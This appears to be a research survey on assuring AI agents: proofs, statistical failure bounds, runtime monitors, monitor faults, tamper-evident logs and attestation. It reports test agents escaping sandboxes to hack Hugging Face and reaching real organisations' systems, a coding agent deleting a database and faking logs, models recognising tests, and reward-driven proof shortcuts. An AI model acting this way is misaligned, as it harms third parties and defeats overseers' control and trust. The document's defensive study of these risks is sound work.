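The main objection to such proofs is that they depend on an accurate world model. The cap rule needs a model containing little more than transfers and a clock. A rule that the assistant must never pay a fraudster needs a model of who is a fraudster, and nobody knows how to write a reliable one. People's reactions to an email are no easier to predict. If the world model is wrong, the proof remains valid but the guarantee may not hold, and an attacker will look for behaviour that the model leaves out.

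One reply is that a world model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution. For example, the operator could treat every new payee as a possible fraudster and limit total transfers to new payees to $500 a day. The operator can then prove that fraud by new payees costs the user at most $500 a day, without predicting anyone's behaviour. However, the limit also stops the assistant from paying an honest new plumber $600.

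Other replies allow for imperfect models. Developers could start with areas that engineers already model well, such as industrial control. AI systems could help build larger models for human experts to audit. The operator could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple fallback when the two diverge, as in runtime assurance for aircraft.

These replies are convincing for harms that an operator can limit by restricting money, permissions or physical movement. They are much weaker for harms that depend on what people believe or do after reading a message, because a cautious model would have to treat almost any message as dangerous. Whether the programme can work for general-purpose agents depends largely on how much useful work they can still do once the world model is cautious enough to trust.

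### The incompleteness proof publicised by NIST

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which is a prompt written to make an AI system break its rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) counts approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails, so the result might seem to mean that a prompt could get past even the assistant's payment cap.

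The theorem itself makes a narrower claim: for any checker, there is a true statement that the checker can't verify. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The statement used in the proof is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits," which is about how complex the prompt is.

To see why a checker can't verify such statements for large n, suppose it could do so for n = 1,000,000. Someone could write a program that tries all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs the corresponding prompt. The program needs to contain only the checker, the search procedure and the number n, so it might be 100,000 bits long. A program shorter than 1,000,000 bits would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement the checker verified.

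The proof doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. No step connects the unverifiable statement to a prompt getting through, and the prompts in the proof even come from the set that the policy blocks. A guardrail can block a prompt without determining how complex it is. A filter that blocks everything can't verify the statement either, yet no adversarial prompt gets past it. A proof that guardrails must fail would at least have to assume that they let useful prompts through, and the theorem contains no such assumption.

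Vassilev's conclusion may still be right about filters that have to interpret language. Attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways, and he cites tests in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. But the theorem doesn't rule out an exact claim about actions or a bound on how often a filter fails. The proof of the payment cap, for example, covers every proposal the assistant could make, including those that an adversarial prompt causes.

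NIST's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to search constantly for new attacks, update guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A payment cap is one way to limit the damage.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs have traditionally taken experts a lot of work. Torlak recorded 158 hours of work on the models behind Cedar's analyses and 505 hours on the proofs. In 2026, AI systems write machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems, so they can presumably take over much of this work. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

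Proofs that took less work would help most where people now settle for testing. Disselkoen and colleagues tested Cedar's Rust code against the model partly because verification tools in 2024 couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. AI systems could help improve those tools and write the longer proofs that production code needs. They could also keep proofs up to date. When Cedar added support for dates and times, a developer needed eight days to extend Torlak's models and proofs, which is too long for an operator who changes an agent's tools every week.

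AI reduces the work of deciding what to prove much less than the work of writing the proof. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the operator needs. For example, proving "T never exceeds 500" doesn't protect the user unless T is in fact the amount of money sent, in dollars. An AI system rewarded for finishing proofs might prove only the statement about T because it is easier. Someone who knows what the agent is for therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions, even if nobody reads the proof.

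AI systems can make that reading easier by turning a formal rule into concrete cases. Most users could say whether they mind two $500 payments on either side of midnight, though few could spot that weakness in a formula for the daily cap. Their answers can reveal that a rule is wrong, but only if they see a case where it gives the wrong result.

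## What failure rate can tests and operating records support?

No proof shows how often the assistant's judge will mistake personal data for harmless text, so an operator has to support a claim about the data rule by counting violations in tests or in use. The best possible result, zero violations in n runs, supports an upper bound on the violation rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose each run breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n runs comply is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, the probability that 299 runs all comply is just under 5%. An operator who sees 299 compliant runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. In general, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

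p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Violation rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no violation | Runs needed with one violation | Time for the clean runs at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 8 years |

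These numbers assume that the checker catches every violation. If it misses half, a clean record of n runs supports a bound of only 6/n.

The operator can greatly reduce testing by focusing on runs where a violation is possible. If the assistant leaks nothing in 120 test runs that each include personal data and an unapproved address, the bound on the leak rate for such runs is 2.5%. If operating records show that at most one ordinary run in 50 presents the same opportunity, the bound for ordinary runs is 0.05%. Reaching that bound by testing ordinary runs would take about 6,000 clean runs. The calculation requires the test opportunities to resemble the real ones.

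### Runs that are not independent

The formula overstates the evidence if runs tend to fail together. One of Huang's telephone rules allows the agent at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it in 456 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66%. But the runs came from 114 tasks, each run four times, and an agent that follows the rule once on a task will probably follow it again on that task. If the four runs always agreed, the last three would add no information. Huang therefore treats only the tasks as independent, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or 2.6%.

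The same problem arises in operating records. Ten thousand runs for one user who always pays the same plumber are weak evidence about other users, so it may be safer to count users than runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for dependence with a model that has two unknowns, the probability that an execution fails and the probability that it fails if the previous one did. When a failure is much more likely after another failure, failures come in clusters, and a long record without failures may only cover the gap between two clusters.

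### Adding up the rules

An operator usually wants a bound on the probability that the agent breaks any rule. Huang proves that the bounds for separate rules can be added, even if the rules aren't independent, as long as the bounds concern the same deployment and the same mix of runs. The chances that each bound is wrong also add up, so ten bounds of 0.1%, each with 95% confidence, give a total bound of 1% with only 50% confidence. To keep 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 99.5% confidence, which takes about 5,300 clean runs instead of 3,000.

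If the operator checks every run against all ten rules, they can treat "breaks at least one rule" as a single event, which needs fewer runs. If 3,000 runs show no violations, the total failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Adding separate bounds for each rule is mainly useful when the evidence for different rules comes from different tests.

Exact claims add nothing to the total failure-rate bound as long as their assumptions hold. If a gate enforces the assistant's cap and revocation rules exactly, the bound for all three rules equals the bound for the data rule alone. The operator has to measure that bound with the gate on, because the agent with the gate is a different deployment from the agent without it.

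### The limits of testing

Critical equipment on civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Testing can't show that a program meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The observer should estimate the probability of another t hours without failure as t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires watching the program run without failure for a billion hours first, or about 114,000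 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to confirm a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

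They also reject combining several versions of a program as a way to reduce testing. Suppose three teams write separate versions, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion executions. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail almost as often as a single version. To find out how often the versions fail together, testers would need as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. An operator who adds a second language model to judge emails has the same problem. Two judges that each miss 1% of leaks would together miss 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, but up to 1% if they tended to miss the same leaks.

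Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because testers would have to observe about 96 deaths.

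*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have since driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Even 271 million miles is barely enough to compare deaths, but crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). These results don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who were writing about proving safety before cars go on sale, because Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers.

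An operator can test a software agent far faster than a car. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and the program that checks the results is correct. Suppose one in 1,000 real requests is of a kind that simulated users never make. The assistant could break the data rule on every such request, so even a billion clean simulated runs can't lower the bound on its failure rate below 0.1%.

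The lowest failure rate that an operator can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the operator can do. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others have attributed to them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

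### What earlier evidence can add

Testing can support a stronger claim if the operator has good reason to trust the system beforehand. Bayesian statistics combines this confidence with test results, but the answer may depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to autonomous vehicles, for which machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence.

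Suppose an assessor has read the proofs about a payment gate and is 90% confident that it can never break the cap. The target is a violation rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on rates just above the target, because the tests are least likely to expose those. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the gate meets the target is at least:

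0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 747 runs, compared with about 3,000 from testing alone. Starting at 50% confidence, it takes 2,943 runs, so a weak prior barely reduces the number of runs needed.

The assessor also needs prior confidence that the failure rate is below the target, not just at it. If the assessor can say only that the gate has a 90% chance of meeting the target, clean runs may not raise that confidence. In the least favourable case, a gate that meets the target fails at exactly the target rate and one that misses it fails at a rate just above, so testing can't distinguish them.

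The method helps most with components simple enough to prove correct. Nobody has good grounds to be 90% confident that a language model judging emails will never miss a leak. A developer's good record is a weak substitute for proof. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and only if the new product resembles the old ones.

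An operator can also build confidence during a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation so far supports a prediction about a limited period ahead, and that prediction determines how far the deployment may expand. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of the pace. After 1,900 clean runs, the probability that the next 100 are also clean is 1,900 / 2,000, or 95%. If the operator wants 95% at every stage, each stage can add only about 5% to the total number of runs, so doubling the total takes about 14 stages.

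### Estimating rare violations in stages

Some methods estimate the probability of an event that is too rare to observe directly by splitting it into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose one run in ten produces an email about money, one in ten of those emails quotes an account balance, and one in ten of those goes to an unapproved address. The probability that a run leaks an account balance this way is then 1 in 1,000, but the operator only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10.

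Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, find such stages automatically. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert each example into a list of numbers, using a neural network's internal representation.
2. Score how close each example is to known failures.
3. Keep the closest 10% and generate new examples that score at least as high as the lowest of them.
4. Repeat until the scores reach the failure region, then multiply the probabilities of the stages.

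The researchers estimated that the method needs roughly 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000, while direct sampling needs about 10 million for an error of 10%. They tested the method on misread handwritten digits and on attempts to get past a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B. In the classifier test, the method's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Neither test involved an agent that takes actions.

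The proved guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Huang notes that this is a lower bound on the risk, whereas showing that the risk is low requires an upper bound. The true risk could be much higher than the estimate if the assistant also leaks data in a way that the score doesn't count as close to failure. The method also has to generate new runs from intermediate stages, so it can't work from a fixed set of records.

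Rare-event estimates are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent or finding near-failures to study. If the estimated lower bound on risk is too high, that may be enough to reject a deployment.

### What resets the count

Changing the model, prompt or tools creates a new deployment with no record of clean runs. Adding a tool can affect even runs that don't use it, because the model usually reads a description of every available tool. A repair also creates a new deployment. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse than the original that fault could be.

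Discarding all earlier evidence after every change may be too strict. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes ways to carry evidence over if the assessor has reason to believe the new version is an improvement. That belief is plausible after a small change to a gate whose code people can read. It is much harder to justify for a new language model, because a model that is better on average can still follow one rule less reliably.

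The count can also lose its value when the agent stays the same but its users change. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent's record with users who pay plumbers may be weak evidence of its reliability for users who run a payroll.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose inputs that cause violations. Suppose a certain wording makes the assistant leak data, but ordinary users would produce it only once in a million runs. A clean record of 100,000 runs would be unsurprising, yet an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time. Wang and colleagues address this by specifying what fraction of users are adversarial. If attackers account for one run in 1,000 and succeed half the time, they add 0.05 percentage points to the violation rate. If they account for one run in ten, they add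 5 percentage points. Anyone giving a risk bound that covers attacks therefore has to specify how frequent the attacks are and which kinds are included, and attackers can change both.

### When the model recognises a test

Test runs can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and safety, describe signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. These signs weaken the assumption that tests are a fair sample of use, though they don't show that the model behaves worse in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If the assistant recognises every test and follows the data rule whenever it recognises one, 3 million clean runs provide no evidence about whether it follows the rule with real users.

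Building tests from real requests makes them harder to recognise as tests. An operator can avoid the problem more directly by having people review a random sample of operating records. If they find no violations in 3,000 sampled runs, the 0.1% bound applies to the agent's behaviour in use during the period sampled, provided that the records are complete and the reviewers would notice a violation. However, any violations they find have already affected someone.

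### Checking the results as they arrive

Operators rarely fix the number of tests in advance and wait until the end to look at the results. Suppose the assistant's true rate of breaking the data rule is one run in 1,000, and the operator restarts the count after each violation. The operator will eventually get 3,000 clean runs in a row by luck, after an average of about 19,000 runs in total. If the operator reports only the last 3,000, they don't support the claimed bound.

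A sequential test avoids this because it remains valid whenever the operator looks. One way to build it is as a series of bets against the claim that at least one run in 1,000 breaks the rule. The operator starts with an imaginary $1, and a set of odds fixed in advance determines how the stake changes:

- After each clean run, multiply the stake by 0.9998 / 0.999, or about 1.0008.
- After each violation, multiply it by 0.2.

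If the violation rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, these bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, which Wang and colleagues also use, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it does reach $20, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

With no violations, this test takes 3,743 runs, about 25% more than the fixed test, and each violation adds about 2,000 runs. But the operator can check the results after every run, stop as soon as the stake reaches $20, or continue after a violation without starting again. The test still requires accurate records and a deployment that doesn't change during the test.

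### Predicting violations from past runs

Some monitors estimate whether the current run is likely to fail, which a bound on the average run can't show. They use a probabilistic model of the agent's earlier behaviour. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that updates such a model while the agent works. Developers define the states by hand, and the software learns how often each action leads from one state to another. For an agent that repairs code, the states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The software then uses the model to estimate the probability of a successful repair and the expected number of steps, so the operator can stop an agent that is probably stuck in a loop.

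*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence on how well this works. Its main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose the relevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs and converts the counts into probabilities. For example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives 17%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every permitted move, so a move missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

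While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will never reach the unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
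|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning cut unsafe runs by 65% while preserving 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer, mostly because the agent then rarely completed a task. Dantas and colleagues give the 65% reduction as their main figure for runtime monitoring, but it comes from one study of household agents.

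In simulated driving, the ProbGuard monitor warned of the violation before it happened in all seven scenarios. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.8 seconds and a hundredth of a second ahead, and the shortest of these was too late to help.

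These results show that 30 runs can be enough for a useful monitor, but they don't establish a risk bound. The researchers calculate that guaranteeing, with 95% confidence, that a predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the simpler guarantee they use in driving, and 530 to 100,000 for a stronger one in household tasks. Even then, if the monitor predicts a 99% chance that the agent will stay safe, the true chance could be 89%.

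The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. Suppose the states for the email assistant record whether it is writing to an unapproved address, but not whether it has read the user's bank balance. The model would then give the same risk whether or not the assistant has read the balance, although it can leak the balance only if it has. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be an average over the two cases. ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them, so they describe the agent only while it behaves as it did in the recorded runs. AgentGuard updates its model, but it can learn about a new kind of violation only after the agent has started to behave differently.

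## How can anyone know that the monitors and records are reliable?

A month without alarms could mean that the agent followed its rules or that the monitor had stopped working, so the record can support a bound on the violation rate only if the monitor was working. In July 2026, two leading AI companies discovered that they had been wrong about which controls were working in their own test environments.

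### Two failures of containment

OpenAI used sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to test how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It had left out its products' safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

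The technical report from OpenAI shows that people and monitoring tools noticed several signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and saw forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. | Responders traced it to a test run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
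| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days later. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day. |

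The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI learned of its part about a week later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring. The June alarm did work, but the people it reached identified the right test and let it continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alarm unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

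OpenAI also reports that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the monitors would have done in July, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve their detection of this behaviour.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company knew. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and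 neither had noticed. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search also overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%, and the designers of the search already knew about all four.

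These incidents are weak evidence about agents in products, because both companies had left product safeguards out of the tests. But they show that an isolation claim can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by December the EU was assessing replies from both companies.

### How a detector can work and still stop nothing

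Suppose a language model judges whether the body of each email contains personal data, and the gate blocks the email if the judge finds any. An update to the email tool then moves the text to a new field. The judge still runs, but it receives an empty body and finds no personal data. Alternatively, the judge may correctly flag the email, but the gate looks for the result under a different name and lets the email through. The software doesn't crash or report an error in either case.

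Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 faults of this general kind in 11 groups of open-source projects. Liao started from published repairs and tested the software before and after each one, using the same harmless marker as input. Liao counted a fault only if the old version missed the marker or failed to act on it, and the repair corrected that failure.

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
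|---|---|---|
| The monitor lacked data that was stored elsewhere. | 5 | An analyser matched a forbidden tool call inside a message, but only the outer message had the label "pending", so it discarded the match. |
| The monitor's result did not lead to the right action. | 5 | In NeMo Guardrails, a text filter found a match, but the software never passed the result to the step that blocks output. |
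| The monitor relied on the wrong one of two descriptions. | 4 | A text field looked harmless, while the structured record of the tool call did not. |
| The monitor did not cover a new type of input or output. | 4 | A monitor checked text messages but not images or text that arrived in pieces. |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected a control such as a block, a pause for approval or a limit on tool use. Liao compared different kinds of test on five of the cases, and the ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

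The 18 cases don't show how common such faults are, because Liao looked for repairs that seemed likely to qualify. A random batch of 55 merged changes contained no confirmed case. The collection also excludes faults that nobody has found and repaired. None of the 18 cases shows that an update broke a working monitor. In eight of them, the developers had added a new type of input or output that the existing safety check did not cover.

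### Planting a known violation

Liao's remedy is to plant a marker that the monitor should catch, and to check both whether the monitor receives it and whether the right action follows. For the assistant, an operator could run this test:

1. Invent a bank balance, and set up an unapproved email address that the operator owns.
2. Propose an email to that address with the balance only in the new text field.
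3. Check that the judge received the balance and flagged it.
4. Check that the gate blocked the email.
5. Check that the alarm reached the person on duty, and what that person did.

The location of the marker matters because if the balance also appears in the old field, the judge will flag the email even if it can't read the new one. Step 4 is necessary because the NeMo Guardrails fault would pass a test that stopped at step 3. The last step goes beyond Liao's method, but OpenAI's June alarm shows why an operator should include it.

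The operator should repeat the test after every software update and on a schedule. With 1,000 runs a day and a daily test, a fault can go unnoticed for at most about 1,000 runs. When a test fails, the operator has to either stop counting the runs since the last successful test as clean or check them again with a working monitor.

Passing the test shows that the connections work. It doesn't establish a detection rate, because the marker is deliberately easy to recognise and the judge might still miss a subtler leak.

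### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Anthropic could search for old violations because it had kept its transcripts. An outsider would also want to know that nobody had altered them. The usual tool for checking this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint.

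In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, write this as hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where eᵢ is the entry and H is the hash function. With invented and shortened fingerprints, the log of a payment might look like this:

| Entry | Data covered by the fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
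| The user asks the assistant to pay the plumber $70. | Entry 1 | 3f9a |
| The gate finds a total of $430 for today and allows the transfer. | Entry 2 and 3f9a | b21c |
| The bank confirms a transfer of $70. | Entry 3 and b21c | 77e0 |

If someone later changes $430 to $400, b21c no longer matches the second entry. Replacing b21c with the correct fingerprint would make 77e0 wrong as well.

An operator who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after a change. A transparency log, which is a list that only allows additions, makes such a change detectable. The operator sends the latest fingerprint to this list at regular intervals, and ideally another organisation runs it. Once 77e0 is on the list, anyone can see that a rewritten log ends in a different fingerprint. Many transparency logs combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one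 remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, showing that one record is among a million takes about 20 fingerprints.

A hash chain exposes changes to log entries, but it can't reveal a payment that was never logged. The agent also shouldn't write the log itself, because a hash chain would preserve any false entries the agent made. In one incident that Ng and colleagues describe, a coding agent deleted a database and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs.

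### Secure hardware and three roles

A log can be intact and still come from the wrong software. Someone could replace the gate with a program that allows every payment and records that each one passed the checks. Attestation is signed evidence of which software and settings were running, usually backed by hardware. When the gate starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the gate's software and signs it with a key that the operator can't extract. Some processors also encrypt the memory so a cloud service's administrators can't read the data.

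RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, divides the work among three roles:

- The attester produces the evidence. Here it is the machine that runs the gate.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the fingerprints of approved software and issues a result.
- The relying party uses that result to make a decision. The user's bank, for example, might accept payments only from an approved gate.

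With this division, the bank doesn't need to understand every type of processor, and the operator doesn't assess its own evidence.

Attestation describes a machine, so someone still has to connect it to the agent's actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. These records can go into a transparency log or serve as evidence for a verifier. Another IETF draft (2026) sketches how to link a signed record of one action, including who authorised it, to evidence from the hardware, so that a verifier can assess both together. Neither draft is an adopted standard.

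### A TRACE record for one payment

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines several of these methods in one signed record. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The specification's page, *TRACE v0.1*, includes a sample record for a payments agent. Here are the record's main fields, adapted to a run in which the assistant reads an invoice, looks up the plumber's account and transfers $70.

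| Field | Entry for this run | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant's identifier | Which agent the record is about |
| Model | Provider, version and a fingerprint of the model's parameters | Whether the stated model is an approved one |
| Runtime | Type of processor and a fingerprint of the software | Whether the approved gate was running |
| Policy | Fingerprint of the file containing the three rules, and the mode "enforce" | Which rules the gate had, and whether it was set to apply them |
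| Data class | "Confidential" | How the operator classified the data |
| Tool transcript | Fingerprint of the list of tool calls, and the number 3 | Whether a list supplied later is the original |
| Build provenance | Fingerprint of the build and the service that made it | Where the software came from |
| Appraisal | The verifier's address and the result "affirming" | Whether the verifier accepted the evidence |
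| Transparency | An address in a public registry | Whether the record matches the registered one |

The record also contains the time and a public key. It has only fingerprints of the files that contain the $70 amount and the text of the rules, so the bank needs those files from the operator to check the payment. The bank calculates the files' fingerprints, compares them with those in the record, and can then read the amount and the cap.

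The entry for the model may be weaker than the others. If the assistant uses a model over the internet, the operator's processor never loads the parameters and can't measure them. Anyone checking the fingerprint would then presumably have to trust the provider, unless the provider supplied its own attestation.

Several of the companies behind TRACE would profit from its adoption. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* lists the developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which processes data inside secure hardware. AMD and Intel sell processors with the necessary features, and Microsoft rents out machines with these features in its cloud. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that buyers need the records, though it doesn't make the records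 less sound. Developers downloaded the reference library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, which indicates interest but not how many agents produce TRACE records. TRACE was a draft when OPAQUE introduced it in June, and its developers expected it to change.

### What attestation leaves open

A valid TRACE record can show that the gate had a particular file of rules and was set to enforce it. The record would still be valid if someone had typed $5,000 in that file instead of $500, if the plumber were a fraudster, if the invoice were false, or if the gate had received the wrong total for the day. The processor measures the software at startup, so the record doesn't rule out that an attacker later exploited a flaw in the software.

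According to Poireault, OPAQUE's chief executive said that wide adoption of TRACE would make it possible to limit agents' actions and prove which actions they took. However, such proof is possible only for actions that pass through the attested software, so a payment made by another route produces no record.

OPAQUE also cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to adopt TRACE, correctly noting that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. But attestation alone would probably not have stopped the agents. They got out through unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had approved, so a fingerprint of that service could still have been correct. Attestation might have helped if OpenAI had required proof that a reasoning monitor was running before any test could start. In Anthropic's case, the important fact was the open internet connection, and the sample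 TRACE record has no separate field for network access.

### Does the record answer the question?

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to know who authorised it and why the gate allowed it. Even an intact log may not contain the answers. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether simple checks of records overlook such gaps. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of record, such as traces, policy logs and delegation tokens, with eight conditions that can remove or damage information. For each case, a checker must decide whether the record establishes eight things: the actor, its authority, the action, the policy, the basis for the decision, the resources affected, the stage of the process and how strongly the rest can be verified.

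A checker that accepted any case with a trace and one that only looked for a valid format each claimed too much in 75% of cases. A checker that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's method, which checks each of the eight properties, never claimed too much, but its average accuracy was only 56%. A checker that always answered "not enough evidence" would never claim too much either, so that result means little without the accuracy. Solozobov also built the cases and derived the correct answers from the way they were built, so the percentages illustrate the mistake but don't show how often real auditors make it.

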